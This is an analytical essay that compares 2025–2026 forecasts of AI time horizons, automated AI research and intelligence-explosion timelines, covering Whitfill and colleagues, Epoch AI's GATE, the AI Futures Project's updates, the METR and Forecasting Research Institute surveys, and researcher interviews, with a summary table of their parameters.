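Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, left out the loop that Davidson and Houlden simulated. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, and assumed that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Extra researchers, human or artificial, then make no difference. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate:

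growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The 1 stands for the direct effect of larger training runs, and r for the better algorithms that come from more experiments. If ε and r stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families in which the models differ in size but share training methods. They got about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. They then used OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. This slowdown delays from 2029 to 2033 the forecast date when AI can do tasks that take a person a month. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed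 more because more of the time before them falls after growth slows.

These estimates of the delay could be too low. The largest models in the two families gained slightly less from extra compute than the smaller ones. If that pattern continues, models will become able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two. Adding human staff to the equation changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

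The horizon has since grown faster than the trend behind this forecast. The old seven-month doubling time meant 3.3-fold growth a year, nearly the same as the growth of OpenAI's research compute. Anthropic reports a four-month doubling time, which means eightfold growth a year. If ε and r were constant, compute would also have had to grow about eightfold a year. Either compute grew that fast, or something outside the model contributed, such as new training methods or AI's work on its successors.

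That forecast takes investment as given, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) tries to explain it. GATE links three modules. The first turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, and the second turns effective compute into tasks that AI can do. The third turns automation into economic output, part of which pays for more AI. Expanding the chip supply quickly costs more than expanding it slowly, so a jump in demand doesn't produce an equal jump in supply. Users choose the settings, so GATE produces scenarios without probabilities.

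In GATE, an imaginary planner makes all the investments to maximize a typical household's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute automation will require, which real investors don't. An optional extension lets the planner learn this gradually, which Epoch AI expects to make investment more moderate. Another extension lowers research spending because some of the benefits go to other firms. Even so, GATE is better suited to estimating what pace of AI development would be best for society than to predicting what competing companies will do. It also leaves out data shortages and all technical progress unrelated to AI.

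### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, includes both growing compute and AI labour in its model. It updates its forecasts every few months and distinguishes several milestones. An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that the company would choose, working alone, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

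In the model, people and AI agents together supply coding labour. AI also acquires research taste, the ability to pick promising experiments. More coding labour and better research taste speed up software research, while compute and human staff follow projected trends. The hardest number to set is the effective compute that an automated coder requires. The model's first version derived it from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

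Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other methods in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates uplift in coding. They assume that the gain (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2x at the time, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder arrives when uplift reaches 20x. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028.

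That date depends heavily on the present uplift. It is spring 2030 if the uplift is 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and autumn 2027 if it is 4x, as Anthropic's employees reported.

The doubling time is just as uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic employees, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain (uplift minus one) rose 12-fold. But the first survey covered heavy users of Claude Code and reported a median, while the second figure is a geometric mean. The first figure is also so close to one that a small error in it matters. If it had been 1.1x, the gain would have risen 30-fold, compared with sixfold if it had been 1.5x. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is much longer than the surveys imply, partly because he defers to colleagues who think the growth is slower.

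All three methods gave similar dates, which gives Kokotajlo some extra confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same people guessed the parameters for each one and all three feed into the same model of effective compute. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its team may have chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

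The August version also simulates the training run of the leading AI model, so software improvements no longer take effect as soon as they are found. This somewhat slows progress after the automated coder. The forecasting model still leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips, and it assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

The forecasters correct for such omissions by hand, so the published forecasts are partly judgement. In some simulated runs, Brendan Halstead caps the gap between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years, because faster chip research would make long gaps unlikely. A quarter of the runs have a minimum gap of six months, to allow for steps that have to happen in sequence. Halstead also lowers the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. The published forecasts also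 assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

### How the 2026 forecasts moved

Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), then moved it slightly earlier in August. By then the group judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

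A larger revision followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, all of them thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

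This is a big revision to base on one estimate, and the share of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI is a guess. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for whether a twofold speed-up becomes a tenfold one. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

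Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the forecasts are too fast. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. This doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate, which concerns another company and relies largely on capability scores. If both are accurate, AI is improving faster on tests than in messy work, and a date extrapolated from tests will be too early.

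### Forecasts that rest on judgement

People can also forecast without a model, but they then have to account for every input and delay in their heads. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, how likely the pace of progress was to triple. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

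The exact question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At 13.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 6 million-fold in six years, so matching that in two years would take growth of about 2,460-fold a year. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, software would have to improve about 550-fold a year, nearly six times its usual pace on a logarithmic scale. The two years would also have to begin by the end of 2026, so an explosion that started in 2028 would almost certainly count as a "no".

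METR also asked what the forecasters would think if AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey considered a tripled pace more likely than not, but some superforecasters were still much more sceptical. With so few participants, one or two people could have shifted any of these medians.

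It may be hard to tell whether the pace has tripled. If Anthropic's progress has doubled from about 15 ECI points a year to 30, it is almost four times as fast as the pace Epoch AI measured before April 2024. But at the elasticity of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use, 30 points correspond to about a 100-fold gain in effective compute, far less than 2,460-fold. The same progress could therefore count as a tripling or not, depending on the conversion. Whether the pace will last two years is a separate question. METR's question uses a hypothetical panel to compare the models' economic value instead of a fixed formula.

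In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI that builds its own successor without human involvement at roughly 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, cite tentative extrapolations that suggest AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028. Neither figure is an estimate of how likely AI progress is to accelerate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gives much later dates, but for general AI. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming general AI arrives before 2100. The definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the same project, reports that the two groups usually expect similar progress, and that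 the experts expect more when they differ.

The experts and superforecasters nearly agree on one important outside input, the capacity of large data centres. The experts expect 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and the superforecasters 86, a difference that is not statistically significant. Capacity was 36 gigawatts in 2024, so the experts' forecast implies growth of about 17% a year. Computing power can grow much faster than that as chips become more efficient and AI takes a larger share of the capacity.

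Interviews provide reasons rather than probabilities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. The sample is far from representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through other participants.

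Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve AI that can do research for internal use, and one in five expected a public release. A company that doesn't release its best model has more chips for its software loop but may weaken the loop that runs through revenue.

### Parameters and boundaries

In the table, "nothing" means that the forecaster had to consider the world as it is likely to be, with all its inputs changing.

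| Forecast | Outcome and date | Probability | Held fixed | Allowed to grow | Delays included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Acceleration: over three years of progress in one, after full automation | 60% | Chips | Software and AI labour | No separate training runs |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Capability: month-long tasks at 50% success in 2033 | None given | Any effect of AI labour on research | Training and experimental compute | None between research and use |
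| *GATE* | Automation and economic growth, on dates that depend on the settings | None given | Technology unrelated to AI | Investment, chips and algorithms | Extra cost of fast expansion |
| Lifland and colleagues, with the August model | Automation: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | "Likely" | AI's effect on making chips | Compute, staff and AI labour | Training of the leading model |
| METR pilot | Acceleration: tripled growth of effective compute for two years, before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Nothing | All inputs | Left to each forecaster |
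| Clark | Automation: AI builds its successor alone by the end of 2028 | About 60% | Nothing | All inputs | Left to the forecaster |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | General AI by 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | 50%, if it arrives before 2100 | Nothing | All inputs | Left to each forecaster |

Members of the AI Futures Project use the same equations and disagree mostly about parameter values. For example, Eli Lifland uses 2.3 for how quickly AI's research taste improves, while Halstead uses 2.69 and Kokotajlo uses 3. Better measurements could bring these estimates closer together, along with estimates of r in Davidson and Houlden's simulation and of the present uplift in coding.

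Measuring r would not reconcile Whitfill and colleagues' compute-only model with Davidson and Houlden's software-only model, because the two assume that different inputs drive progress. A million free copies of the world's best researcher would not speed up anything in the first model but would drive all the progress in the second. The software-only model also assumes that the slowdown in chip purchases, which delays the other forecast by years, has already happened. Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only if compute is the bottleneck, or until a software-driven explosion begins. Choosing between the models would require measuring how well extra labour makes up for missing experiments.

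Davidson and Houlden's 60% assumes full automation, while the METR experts' 20% includes the chance that it comes too late, so the two forecasts are closer than they look. If full automation were the only way to triple the pace and the two outcomes were equally demanding, a one-in-three chance of early enough automation would account for the difference. For a world in which AI can replace researchers, the experts' estimate is above 50%, which is close to Davidson and Houlden's.

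Some forecasts also leave out politics. The AI Futures Project estimates how fast AI could progress if nobody slowed it down, while a panel member who expects regulation or a pause has to account for it. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every technical parameter and still give dates years apart.

The gap between 2027 and 2050 is too large to explain this way. Top-expert-dominating AI is, if anything, more demanding than the panel's general AI, and Halstead thinks it quite unlikely that getting there from the automated coder would take five years or more, once faster chip research is taken into account. That points to the early 2030s at the latest if the automated coder arrives on schedule. Most of the panel evidently expects automation to come much later or the feedback to be much weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert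 is substantially underestimating progress. Faster progress on benchmarks is a reason to expect automation sooner, but it is little evidence of how strong the feedback will be once automation arrives.
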